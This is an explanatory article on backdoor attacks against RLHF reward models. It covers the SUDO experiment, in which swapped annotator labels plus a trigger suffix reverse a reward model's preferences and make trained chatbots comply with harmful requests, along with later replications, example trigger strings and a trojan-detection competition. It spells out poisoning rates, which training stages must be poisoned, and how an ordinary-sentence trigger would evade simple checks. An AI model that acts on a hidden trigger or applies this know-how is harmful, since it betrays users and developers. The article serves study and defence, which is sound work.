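# Backdoor trigger suffixes in preference models: how hidden strings can shift learned rewards

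## How a reward model learns preferences, and how a suffix can change its scores

A reward model, which some authors call a preference model, is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. AI developers train reward models on human choices between responses, then use the scores to train the language models behind chatbots. Anyone who supplies or tampers with those choices therefore has some influence over how the chatbot behaves. In a backdoor attack on a reward model, an attacker alters part of the training data so that a short string in the prompt, the trigger, reverses the model's ranking of responses. A trigger suffix is a trigger at the end of the prompt. Without the trigger, the model ranks responses about as well as one trained on unaltered data, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the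 change.

### From human choices to a trained language model

The training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. The developer first needs a language model that can follow instructions. People then compare responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) to write responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods the first ChatGPT shared, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. Newer recipes have many more stages, and much of their reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers, but reward models remain in use. DeepSeek's R1 recipe, for instance, ends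 with a round that mixes checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

The most common kind of reward model rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Take a prompt x, a response *a* that the annotator preferred and a response *b* that the annotator rejected. The difference between their rewards is the margin:

m(x) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

and the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* is, according to the formula,

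P(a beats b) = σ(m(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a margin m(x) of zero gives 0.5. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss, −log σ(m(x)), over all comparisons.

Suppose the rewards are 1.2 for the preferred response and −0.4 for the rejected one. The margin is 1.6, which gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.83 and a loss of 0.18. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the same rewards would give that choice a probability of 0.17 and a loss of 1.78, and training would push strongly to reverse the order of the rewards.

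In the last step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

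### Poisoning, and the condition for a backdoor

Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour the attacker wants. A backdoor is such a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Standard evaluations can therefore miss it, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

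Papers usually state the size of an attack as a poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. The rate can mislead because the number of poisoned examples an attack needs may not grow with the dataset. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were too few. Those backdoors made the language models write gibberish, and reward models may not behave the same way, but the result is a good reason to report the number of poisoned examples along with the rate.

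For a reward model, Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, who used the string "SUDO" as their trigger, wrote down what the attacker is after. With t for the trigger and x + t for the prompt with the trigger appended, the condition is

m(x) > 0 and m(x + t) < 0.

The plain prompt gets the human ranking, and the prompt with the suffix gets the opposite.

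A suffix in the prompt can change which response scores higher, even though both responses share that prompt. If a reward were simply a score for the prompt plus a score for the response, the suffix's effect would cancel out of the comparison. But the usual reward model is a language model with one small extra layer, which converts the network's internal state at the last token into a number, and that state depends on the prompt and the response together. The network can therefore learn that a response feature that normally raises the score should lower it when the prompt ends with a certain string. It learns this from comparisons that include the string and have their labels swapped. The loss on these comparisons falls as m(x + t) decreases, while the loss on clean comparisons falls as m(x) increases, and a large network can reduce both losses.

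### Two ways for a suffix to move a score

The table shows three possible results of adding a suffix to the prompt for the earlier pair, which had rewards of 1.2 and −0.4.

| Prompt | Reward of preferred response | Reward of rejected response | Margin | P(preferred wins) | Change in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.83 | |
| Suffix lowers both by 3 | −1.8 | −3.4 | 1.6 | 0.83 | −3 |
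| Suffix moves them 1.35 in opposite directions | −0.15 | 0.95 | −1.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Suffix does both | −3.15 | −2.05 | −1.1 | 0.25 | −3 |

Moving the two rewards 1.35 in opposite directions reverses the preference without changing their average, whereas a larger drop of 3 in both rewards leaves the ranking the same.

Any effect of a suffix splits in this way. Write s(y) for the change in the reward of response y when the suffix goes on. Then

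s(y) = c + d(y),

where c is the average change over the responses to that prompt, and d(y) is what remains for each response. Call c the common shift and d(y) the response-specific shift. The new margin is the old one plus d(a) − d(b), and c does not appear in it. In the example, 1.6 − 1.35 − 1.35 = −1.1. The exact value of c depends on which responses go into the average, so a third response would alter it, but the difference d(a) − d(b) stays the same whatever the company. A suffix can satisfy the backdoor condition only through its response-specific shift.

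### Where the common shift cancels

The training loss depends only on the margin, so adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the mathematics, explains that in general, adding any constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the original scores from the shifted ones. It suggests fixing the sum of the scores at zero as one way to resolve this.

 

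Reward models have even more of this freedom, because people compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a data set that compares poems with poems and programs with programs, but never poems with programs. Such data provides no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. For the same reason, swapped labels train only the response-specific shift, and if a trigger also lowers all rewards, that drop is a by-product.

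Shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount also doesn't change which one is picked as best, because their ranking stays the same.

The case of policy training needs one more formula. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the KL-penalised problem, in which the best possible policy gives response y the probability

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

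where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c to every reward multiplies each numerator by e^(c/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, and the two cancel. Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt therefore have the same optimal policy. (The same formula, read backwards, assigns an implicit reward to any policy.)

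If the starting model writes only *a* or *b*, each half of the time, then with β = 1 the optimal policy writes the preferred response, *a*, with probability 0.83 on the plain prompt. That probability stays at 0.83 after the suffix that lowers both rewards by 3, but falls to 0.25 after the suffix that reverses the margin. With β = 0.1, the policy would write *a* almost always on the plain prompt and *b* almost always after the reversing suffix, so a weak penalty can turn a modest reversal of the reward margin into a nearly complete reversal of the policy's choice.

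This result applies only at the optimum and only to the effect of rewards. The starting model may itself respond differently to a prompt that ends in a strange string, and real training stops well short of the optimum. Still, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, removes the common shift c at every step. As Lambert describes it, GRPO scores a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels c exactly, and divides by the standard deviation. The division matters for backdoors because, in a group of two, it produces the same pair of values whatever the margin between the rewards, so a slight reversal pushes the policy as hard as a large one.

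A common shift in scores can still matter in at least one case. Lambert advises developers to score only finished responses and to penalize responses that run past the length limit. If that penalty is a fixed number, a common shift of −3 lowers the score of every finished response relative to unfinished ones.

### Where the common shift counts

Developers also use reward models to choose training data, often by comparing responses to different prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Choosing the best response to each prompt selects one from every prompt. Choosing the five best overall selects two from the third prompt, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and none from the fifth. If a suffix on the third prompt lowered all its rewards by 3, the per-prompt selection would stay the same, but the overall selection would no longer include any responses to that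 prompt. A filter that keeps everything above a fixed threshold would drop them too.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this matters in practice, though without any triggers. They used six open reward models to score four human-rated responses to each of 378 prompts, and kept the 30 percent of responses with the highest scores. Then they shifted each prompt's scores by a constant (the mean score of a separate set of responses to that prompt) and selected again. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but between 23 and 50 percent of the selected responses changed, and the average helpfulness of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

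The constants that pairwise training leaves undetermined held useful information in these models, and a suffix that disturbs them can do damage without reversing any preferences. It is less clear whether the damage extends to a model trained on the selected data, because when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on the original and the shifted selections, their judges found no difference between the two. Absolute scores are unreliable even without an attack. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of the data kept 46 to 60 percent on a related data set.

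### The measures and what they hide

Clean accuracy is the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks as humans did, and triggered accuracy is the same share with the trigger in the prompt. A trigger that reverses every margin also corrects the pairs the model had ranked wrongly, so a model with a clean accuracy of 74 percent would have a triggered accuracy of 26 percent, not zero. A triggered accuracy near 50 percent is ambiguous, because a trigger that only scrambles the ranking would also produce it.

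The flip rate avoids this by measuring, among pairs the model first ranked correctly, the share it ranks wrongly once the string is added. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a flip rate of 92.5 percent for a published SUDO model whose triggered accuracy Rando and Tramèr had put at 27 percent. Both figures describe a nearly complete reversal. But flip rates depend on how many attempts the tester makes, so a rate from one fixed string measures something different from a rate from a search. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tries the trigger once, with a single string. For other alterations, it counts a flip if any of five pairs of added phrases succeeds, or any of up to 15 rounds of rewording.

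Accuracy and the flip rate both treat a fall in margin from 0.1 to −0.1 the same as a fall from 3 to −3, so Rando and Tramèr also plotted the margins themselves. An average margin can stay positive even when many individual pairs reverse. Margins from different reward models also do not share a scale. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats raw rewards as not meaningfully comparable between models and converts them to ranks within each prompt. Another option is to divide each margin by the spread of that model's scores on plain prompts.

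The mean reward change is the average reward with the string minus the average without it. It is the easiest measure to compute, but it is easy to misread because it captures only the shift common to all responses, not the response-specific shift. In the table above, it is −3 for a suffix that leaves the ranking unchanged and 0 for one that reverses it. It is useful for judging a threshold filter but is very weak evidence of a reversed preference.

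For the policy, as opposed to the reward model, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears. This rate needs to be compared with the rate on prompts without the trigger, because a model that misbehaves anyway would also score highly. It also depends on the classifier used to detect the behaviour. When a clean reward model scores the responses, a trigger left in the prompt may shift the scores even though the responses are no worse. Rando and Tramèr deleted the trigger before scoring, so that any difference in reward had to come from the responses.

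### Two controls

A study that reports how a trigger affects a poisoned reward model also needs to test the same string on an unpoisoned one. An odd string might change any reward model's scores, so without this control, readers can't tell how much of the effect comes from the poisoning. Rando and Tramèr ran this control, and their unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model ranked 73.1 percent of pairs correctly without the string and 73.3 percent with it.

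A test for a backdoor also needs to run a random string, of about the same length as the trigger and in the same place, on the poisoned model. Poisoning could make any unfamiliar suffix disrupt the model's rankings, which is a different problem from a backdoor that responds to a trigger only the attacker knows. Souly and colleagues used a stricter version of this test in their work on language models. They tried strings that resembled the trigger without matching it and measured how often the model behaved normally, which they call near-trigger accuracy. It stayed high, so similar strings rarely activated the backdoor in those models.

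## The SUDO experiment: poisoned reward models and the chat models trained on them

A few months before Rando and Tramèr published their experiment, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BadGPT*, planted a backdoor in a small reward model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They poisoned 10 percent of its training examples with the trigger word "cf". The trigger then worked on 97 percent of reviews, and a GPT-2 policy trained on the rewards also learned the backdoor. But a task with two possible answers is easy to attack, and their attacker controlled the whole training process.

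Rando and Tramèr gave their attacker much less power and a more ambitious goal. The attacker controls only a small share of the human comparisons and wants one string that makes a chatbot comply with any harmful request. The name "SUDO" comes from the Unix command that lets a user run anything. Several later papers start from their data or their released models, so this section describes their measurements in some detail.

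### The dishonest annotator

The experiment follows the procedure Anthropic used in 2022 to collect comparisons for an early assistant. An annotator wrote a prompt, often one meant to draw out a harmful response, read two responses from a model that had not yet learned to refuse, and marked the less harmful one. The attacker is one of these annotators, who writes a harmful request, adds SUDO to the end, and marks the more harmful response as the less harmful one. The attacker cannot write the responses and has no access to later stages of training.

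The attack also requires the developer to reuse the same prompts when training the policy. New prompts would not end in SUDO, so the poisoned reward model would never reward the policy for a harmful answer to a triggered prompt. Anthropic's procedure did reuse prompts, so the assumption was realistic at the time. It also had the same person write the prompt and rank the responses. Rando and Tramèr point out in a footnote that a developer could split the two jobs. An honest second annotator would then rank the responses to triggered prompts correctly, and the attack would fail.

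Rando and Tramèr poisoned the data themselves, without involving any annotators in the experiment. They started with the part of Anthropic's published comparisons that annotators had judged for harmlessness. In a random share of these, they appended SUDO to the prompt and swapped the labels. They did this at six poisoning rates, from 0.5 percent (212 comparisons) to 10 percent (4,253). The models were Meta's LLaMA-2, released in 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B).

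Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was the starting point for both the reward model and the policy. Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data "out of simplicity", so the policy had already seen some harmful responses to prompts ending in SUDO before reinforcement learning began. They say the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean, but an experiment on newer models casts doubt on this.

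### What 212 swapped labels do to a reward model

The table gives each reward model's clean and triggered accuracy in percent. The test set had about 2,200 pairs, so differences of a point or two are within sampling error.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | 7B, clean | 7B, triggered | 13B, clean | 13B, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
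| 1% | about 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Poisoning barely changes accuracy on prompts without the trigger, even when a tenth of the labels are swapped. All six poisoned 7B models scored slightly higher on these prompts than the unpoisoned one, though the difference is too small to mean much.

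Triggered accuracy drops steeply and then levels off as poisoning increases. For the 7B model, the first 212 swapped comparisons account for two-thirds of the total fall, and the next 4,000 for the remaining third. Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning beyond 5 percent brings diminishing returns for the attacker. This is partly because a complete reversal would give about 26 percent accuracy, so at 28.2 percent it can fall only about two more points.

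Model size had no clear effect on resistance to poisoning. The 13B model was slightly more resistant at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent and much less resistant at 3 percent. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models trained on poisoned preferences, also found that larger models are not inherently more resistant. It further found that an attack's effect grows with the logarithm of the poisoning rate.

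To see effects that accuracy doesn't capture, Rando and Tramèr plotted each test pair's margin with SUDO against its margin without it. For unpoisoned models, the two margins rise together, as expected if the string has no effect. For poisoned models, they are negatively correlated, and the correlation strengthens with the poisoning rate. The trigger therefore tends to cause the most confident errors on pairs that the poisoned model otherwise ranks most confidently.

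SUDO's response-specific shift is not a fixed amount but roughly proportional to the preference the trained network would otherwise have had. To turn a margin of 1.6 into −1.6, the shift has to contribute −3.2, while a margin of 0.2 needs only −0.4. Neither the accuracies nor the margins contain the common shift, so it remains unknown whether SUDO also raises or lowers all the scores for a prompt.

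### Does it matter which comparisons, or which string?

An attacker might do better by choosing which comparisons to poison. Rando and Tramèr tried two strategies on the 7B model. An "oracle" attacker poisons the pairs in which one response is far more harmful than the other, as judged by a clean reward model. A "narrow" attacker poisons only prompts about a single topic, murder. These are the triggered accuracies:

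| Poisoning rate | Random pairs | Oracle | Murder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5 | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 1% | 42.3 | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| 3% | 38.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| 4% | 30.4 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| 10% | 27.2 | 26.9 | not tested |

They conclude that both strategies perform about as well as random poisoning. That is right at poisoning rates of 4 percent and above. At lower rates, the gaps are too large to come from the choice of test pairs, but they don't consistently favor either approach. Random poisoning is ahead at 0.5 percent and 8 or 9 points behind at 3 percent. The most likely explanation is variation between training runs. No figure comes with a spread over repeated runs, and the 13B model with random poisoning at 3 percent scored 29.5, about the same as the 7B models with targeted poisoning. At low poisoning rates, a single figure could therefore be off by perhaps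 5 or 10 points.

More surprisingly, at a 5 percent poisoning rate, SUDO reverses rankings nearly as often in the "murder only" column as it does after random poisoning. The attacker poisoned only examples about murder, but the test prompts cover the whole range of harmful requests, so the reward model generalized the trigger's effect to topics that were not poisoned.

The choice of string mattered little too. Rando and Tramèr trained further 7B reward models on six other triggers:

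- a single dollar sign, which is one token long
- "chuela2502", a made-up word with digits
- a jumble of digits, brackets and punctuation
- "BeHarmfulNow", which describes the behaviour the attacker wants
- five question marks
- "SuperGodModeActivated", a long compound

The results appear mainly in a figure, where all six strings follow much the same curves as SUDO, with clean accuracy staying flat and triggered accuracy falling as the poisoning rate rises. The strings differ in ways that might have mattered, but none had a clear advantage. "BeHarmfulNow" has a meaning that a language model could act on, while the jumble has none. Ordinary prompts can end in a question mark, so a model has to learn to distinguish five of them from one. With hundreds of examples that pair a string with swapped labels, the reward model can apparently learn the association regardless of what the string means.

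This result concerns reward models. Rando and Tramèr's appendix compares triggers in chat models only at a poisoning rate of 3 percent, and at that rate SUDO failed to produce a working backdoor after one pass through the data. The comparison therefore cannot establish that all seven triggers work equally well in a chat model. Rando and Tramèr later helped organize a competition to find the triggers in five poisoned chat models, and those triggers did differ in how well they worked.

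### A reversed ranking or a scrambled one

A triggered accuracy of 27.2 percent does not prove that the trigger reverses the model's rankings. If SUDO only added errors, misranking 63 percent of the pairs that the model had ranked correctly and leaving its existing mistakes unchanged, triggered accuracy would also be 27 percent. Telling the two apart requires separate results for the pairs that the model ranked correctly without the trigger and those it ranked incorrectly.

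The 7B reward model with 10 percent poisoning is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the research group's account, ethz-spylab. *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a 2026 paper mainly about detecting and repairing such failures, reports new measurements of it. Without the trigger, the model correctly ranked 73.9 percent of the 2,312 pairs in the harmlessness test set, or about 1,708 pairs. Adding SUDO flipped 1,580 of these, a flip rate of 92.5 percent.

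Together with the triggered accuracy from 2023, this is enough to estimate what happened to the other pairs:

- With SUDO in the prompt, 27.2 percent of 2,312 pairs come out right, or about 629.
- Of the 1,708 pairs that were right before, 128 stayed right.
- The remaining 501 must therefore come from the 604 pairs that the model had ranked wrongly.

So SUDO reverses the model's rankings, including the wrong ones, and corrected about 83 percent of its mistakes. A trigger that scrambled the rankings would have changed about half of each group, and one that only did damage would have corrected nothing. The 83 percent is an estimate because it combines measurements from two papers. An error of one percentage point in the triggered accuracy would move it by about four points, so only a much larger error would bring it near 50 percent. It is not very surprising that the estimate is below 92.5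 percent, since pairs that a model ranks wrongly tend to be close calls, and an imperfect reversal can easily leave their order unchanged.

Other alterations had far less effect on the same model. Rewording flipped 30.7 percent of the initially correct pairs and adding phrases of praise and warning flipped 26.6 percent, even though both methods had several attempts at each pair and SUDO had only one. This is evidence against the idea that poisoning had made the model fragile in general, but it is not conclusive because neither paper tested the poisoned model with a random string of similar length.

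*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also reports a test on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. Each pair set a correct answer against a wrong one written by a language model. Without the trigger, the model ranked just 63.6 percent of the pairs correctly, so it may have been judging style as much as truth. Adding SUDO flipped 665 of those correct rankings, or 96.9 percent, even though the attacker had swapped labels only on comparisons about harm. The learned rule therefore looks more like "reverse your usual preference after SUDO" than "prefer the harmful response after SUDO". The murder-only attack also supports this interpretation.

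If a developer uses one reward model for several purposes, such as safety, accuracy and tone, an attacker who had handled only the safety data could reverse all of them.

### From the reward to the policy

A reversed reward model does no harm until a policy is trained on its scores. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this step. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, about one training prompt in twenty ends in SUDO. The reward model scores harmful answers to these prompts above harmless ones, so each update makes the policy more likely to answer them harmfully. On all other prompts, the same reward model rewards harmless answers, so the policy learns to be harmless there.

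A clean 7B reward model then scored the policies' responses to 224 test prompts, each run with and without SUDO. SUDO made no difference to the unpoisoned policy and little difference at poisoning rates below 5 percent. The backdoor appeared at 5 percent and was stronger at 10 percent. In one prompt, a user asks whether to run over a person who is standing in front of the car and won't move. With SUDO at the end of that prompt, the 13B policy poisoned at 4 percent replied, "Sorry, what was that?", while the one poisoned at 5 percent answered yes.

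This is ten times the poisoning rate that pushed the reward model's triggered accuracy well below 50 percent. Triggered accuracy poorly predicts what the policy will do. The 7B reward models poisoned at 4 and 5 percent had similar accuracy on triggered pairs, 30.4 and 28.2 percent, but only one of them led to a policy with a backdoor.

Something else must have changed between 4 and 5 percent. Rando and Tramèr suggest two possible causes. A higher poisoning rate makes the reward model more confident in its reversed preferences, and it also puts more triggered prompts into policy training. They used the same poisoned data for both stages, so the two always increase together. Training a policy on the prompts from the 3 percent run with the reward model from the 10 percent run would show how much each contributes.

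The same caution applies to the finding that policy size does not matter. Both the 7B and the 13B policies became vulnerable at 5 percent, but all of them were trained against 7B reward models. The result shows that a larger policy is no harder to corrupt with a given reward model. The experiment did not test larger reward models, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards.

A poisoning rate of 3 percent was enough to backdoor the policy under some conditions. It worked with two passes through the prompts (epochs) instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5 percent. It also worked when the attacker poisoned only the most harmful conversations about murder. That policy misbehaved on triggered prompts about murder but much less on other topics, whereas the reward models poisoned on murder alone had reversed their rankings on every topic.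 A likely reason is that SUDO appeared only in the policy's training prompts about murder, so the policy never received the rewards that the reward model would have given for harmful answers on other topics. At 3 percent, training the policy to be helpful as well as harmless did not change how far the backdoor generalized.

Rando and Tramèr conclude from the two-epoch run that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy trains on. The policy trained on about 2,550 triggered prompts in two passes at 3 percent and about 2,130 in one pass at 5 percent, yet the 5 percent run produced the stronger backdoor. But this comparison does not isolate the rate, because the reward model poisoned at 3 percent had a weaker backdoor to start with (38.2 percent triggered accuracy, against 28.2 percent for the other) and the second pass repeated the same 1,280 prompts.

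Later evidence from other kinds of training suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues, including Rando, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed, and varied the amount of ordinary data mixed in. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the amount of clean data. They did not test reinforcement learning. Since every SUDO run drew on a data set of the same size, the 5 percent threshold could equally be a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. In a data set of a million comparisons, an attacker would need to poison 50,000 if the percentage matters, but still only about 2,000 if the number does.

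### What the clean reward score misses

Rando and Tramèr report that poisoning left the policies' average reward on plain prompts unchanged, which would make the backdoor hard to notice. But their samples suggest that any user would notice a problem at once at the highest poisoning rate, 10 percent. In the appendix, which prints responses to randomly chosen prompts, the 7B and 13B policies poisoned at that rate answer one plain prompt after another with only an ellipsis. An ellipsis is harmless, so a reward model trained on harmlessness is unlikely to give it a low score.

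The policies poisoned at 5 percent did respond to plain prompts in words, usually with a short refusal or an expression of confusion. Unpoisoned policies often did the same ("Sorry, what?"), so poisoning alone does not explain the poor quality. Some triggered responses instead repeated one phrase dozens of times. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training was brittle. They had added degenerate text to the reward model's data as rejected responses and adjusted the penalty on the KL divergence, but the problem remained.

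The scores therefore support only the claim that, at poisoning rates of 5 percent and above, SUDO makes these policies' responses more harmful on average. They don't measure how often a triggered policy gives usable help with a harmful request, which would require an attack success rate based on reading the responses.

### Why the policy holds out longer than the reward model

RLHF's resistance to poisoning arises in policy training, after the reward model has been trained. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, swapping 212 labels was enough to poison the reward model, where the comparisons have most of their effect. This makes it hard to believe their suggestion that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to cope with noisy labels. They reason that annotators often disagree about which response is more harmless, so a few more wrong labels might not matter.

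Another of the paper's observations fits better. In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker can write the harmful response that the model will imitate, but in reinforcement learning the policy writes its own responses, and training can only strengthen what it already produces occasionally. If the policy never gives a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, the reward model's reversed preference has no harmful answer to reward.

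The formula for the optimal policy shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose that, after the trigger, a harmful response scores 1.1 above a harmless one, as in the earlier example, and that β is 0.3. The optimal policy then multiplies the starting odds of the harmful response by e^(1.1/0.3), or about 39. If the starting model writes the harmful response 10 percent of the time, the optimal policy writes it 81 percent of the time, but a starting rate of 0.1 percent rises to only 4 percent.

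Real training may achieve even less. With about 2,130 triggered prompts and one response to each, a response with a probability of 0.1 percent would appear about twice per epoch. This would explain why more epochs and more triggered prompts both helped. It also suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the starting model, which in the SUDO experiment had already trained on poisoned examples.

A gap between learned preference and behaviour also appears when there is no separate reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports on two models trained directly on preference pairs, 10 percent of which were poisoned. After training, both models assigned the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative in over 98 percent of the poisoned pairs, but the attack succeeded on only 30 percent of triggered prompts for one model and 7 percent for the other.

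### The attack on newer models

The closest thing to a replication on current models is *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026). They used the same harmlessness data, swapped labels in the same way and reused the prompts in PPO, but with Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer. Most usefully, they poisoned the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data separately, and read the policy's responses to 250 held-out harmful questions to see whether it had complied.

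Poisoning only the reward model left the attack success rate near zero, even when 5 percent of the comparisons were swapped, the rate at which SUDO had worked. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data failed too, because PPO with a clean reward model removed the backdoor. Poisoning both largely succeeded. For Llama-3 8B, a clean reward model scored triggered responses below plain ones only if both stages had been poisoned. In fine-tuning, it was enough to poison 0.5 percent of the 4,500 refusal examples, or about 22.

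This is what one would expect if reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour the policy already has. The poisoned reward models must have learned something, since they preserved a backdoor that clean ones removed, but they could not create one. A variant of the experiment supports this explanation. Sanderson and colleagues used different triggers for fine-tuning and the reward model, as if two attackers were working without knowledge of each other. In the Llama policy, the fine-tuning trigger then caused no measurable change in the scores that a clean reward model gave the responses, and the reward model's trigger caused almost none. A poisoned reward model apparently preserves a backdoor only if fine-tuning has already tied the same trigger to harmful behaviour.

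Rando and Tramèr present the SUDO result as the effect of an annotator who corrupts comparisons, but their policies were also fine-tuned on poisoned data, so the main runs match the condition in which Sanderson and colleagues succeeded. The footnote about clean fine-tuning data may still be correct for LLaMA-2. The newer models were first fine-tuned on 4,500 explicit refusals of harmful requests, which would make harmful responses rarer at the start of reinforcement learning than in a model fine-tuned on Anthropic's often evasive dialogues. The trigger and training settings also differed. Still, a developer who fine-tunes on trusted data and teaches the model to refuse before reinforcement learning probably has more protection than the 5 percent threshold suggests.

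Model size mattered more here than in 2023. Sanderson and colleagues report that the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted the combined attack even when they swapped 10 percent of the reward model's comparisons, while the larger models did not. The 2023 comparison covered only 7B and 13B models, so it could not have shown a threshold below 7B.

In the newer experiment, fine-tuning alone was enough to make the backdoor work on unseen prompts. With 2 percent of the refusal examples poisoned, about 90 in all, the models complied with more than 90 percent of triggered harmful questions they had not seen in training, as long as no later stage removed the backdoor. This contradicts another conclusion from 2023. Rando and Tramèr had fine-tuned 7B models on the poisoned data without reinforcement learning, at poisoning rates of 5 and 10 percent, and found that SUDO did not carry over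 to unseen prompts. They inferred that reinforcement learning is what makes the backdoor universal.

The difference probably lies in the training examples. Sanderson and colleagues replaced refusals with responses that did what the prompt asked. The SUDO models had to imitate whichever response Anthropic's annotators had rejected, which was often scarcely worse than the preferred one. In one pair, about how to ambush a politician, one response amounts to "I have no idea" and the other to "this is a very serious question". Swapping those two teaches a model nothing about complying. A model that learns by imitation needs examples of the behaviour itself, but a reward model only has to compare responses, so it can still learn from thousands of such pairs that the order reverses after SUDO.

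Rando and Tramèr list the borrowed data as a limitation of their study for a related reason. The responses came from Anthropic's models, not the ones under attack. A real annotator could choose prompts on which the target model was already close to misbehaving, which would make the attack easier than the experiment suggests. The experiment also assumes that nobody checks the labels, and such checks would make the attack harder. The obvious check, looking for unusual strings that recur at the end of prompts, would find 212 copies of SUDO in minutes but might well miss a trigger that was an ordinary sentence.

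Current training recipes also have more stages, and some of these weaken the attack. Sanderson and colleagues added a clean round of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model, between fine-tuning and PPO. This round suppressed most of the fine-tuning backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could not restore it. A backdoor planted in the DPO data itself survived better. Baumann's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* also applies the SUDO attack to DPO.

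Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO because, in their view, it scores responses by fixed rules, which poisoned preference data can't affect. That is true when the rules check a mathematical answer, but GRPO can also take its scores from a reward model, and poisoned preferences can then affect it by the same route as PPO. GRPO might even need less poisoning, since it can update the policy as strongly when the reward margin is reversed by a small amount as by a large one, but neither group tested this.

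## Five backdoored chat models: how the effect varies with the string

Rando and Tramèr compared seven triggers in reward models and found that all worked about equally well. A 2024 competition allows a similar comparison one stage later, in chat models. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) planted a different trigger in each of five chat models and challenged teams to find the strings. *Competition Report* describes the contest, which ran alongside SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

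The organizers used the SUDO method on LLaMA-2 7B but poisoned 25 percent of the comparisons, or about 10,500 of 42,000, to ensure a strong backdoor in every model. The strings were CalatheaOrnata (a houseplant), a run of digits and punctuation, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal!. They differ in length, readability and character types so that no search method could rely on one property.

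The organizers trained the reward model on the same comparisons without the poison, and used it only to score the chat models' replies. As in the SUDO experiment, the suffix never reaches it, so a lower score reflects a change in the chat model's behaviour, not the scorer's. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024), which tested whether the implicit rewards of these five models expose their triggers, gives an example. When asked for a list of bad insults, a model replies "Please don't do that." With CalatheaOrnata at the end of the request, the reply begins "Yes!"

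### How far each suffix moved its model

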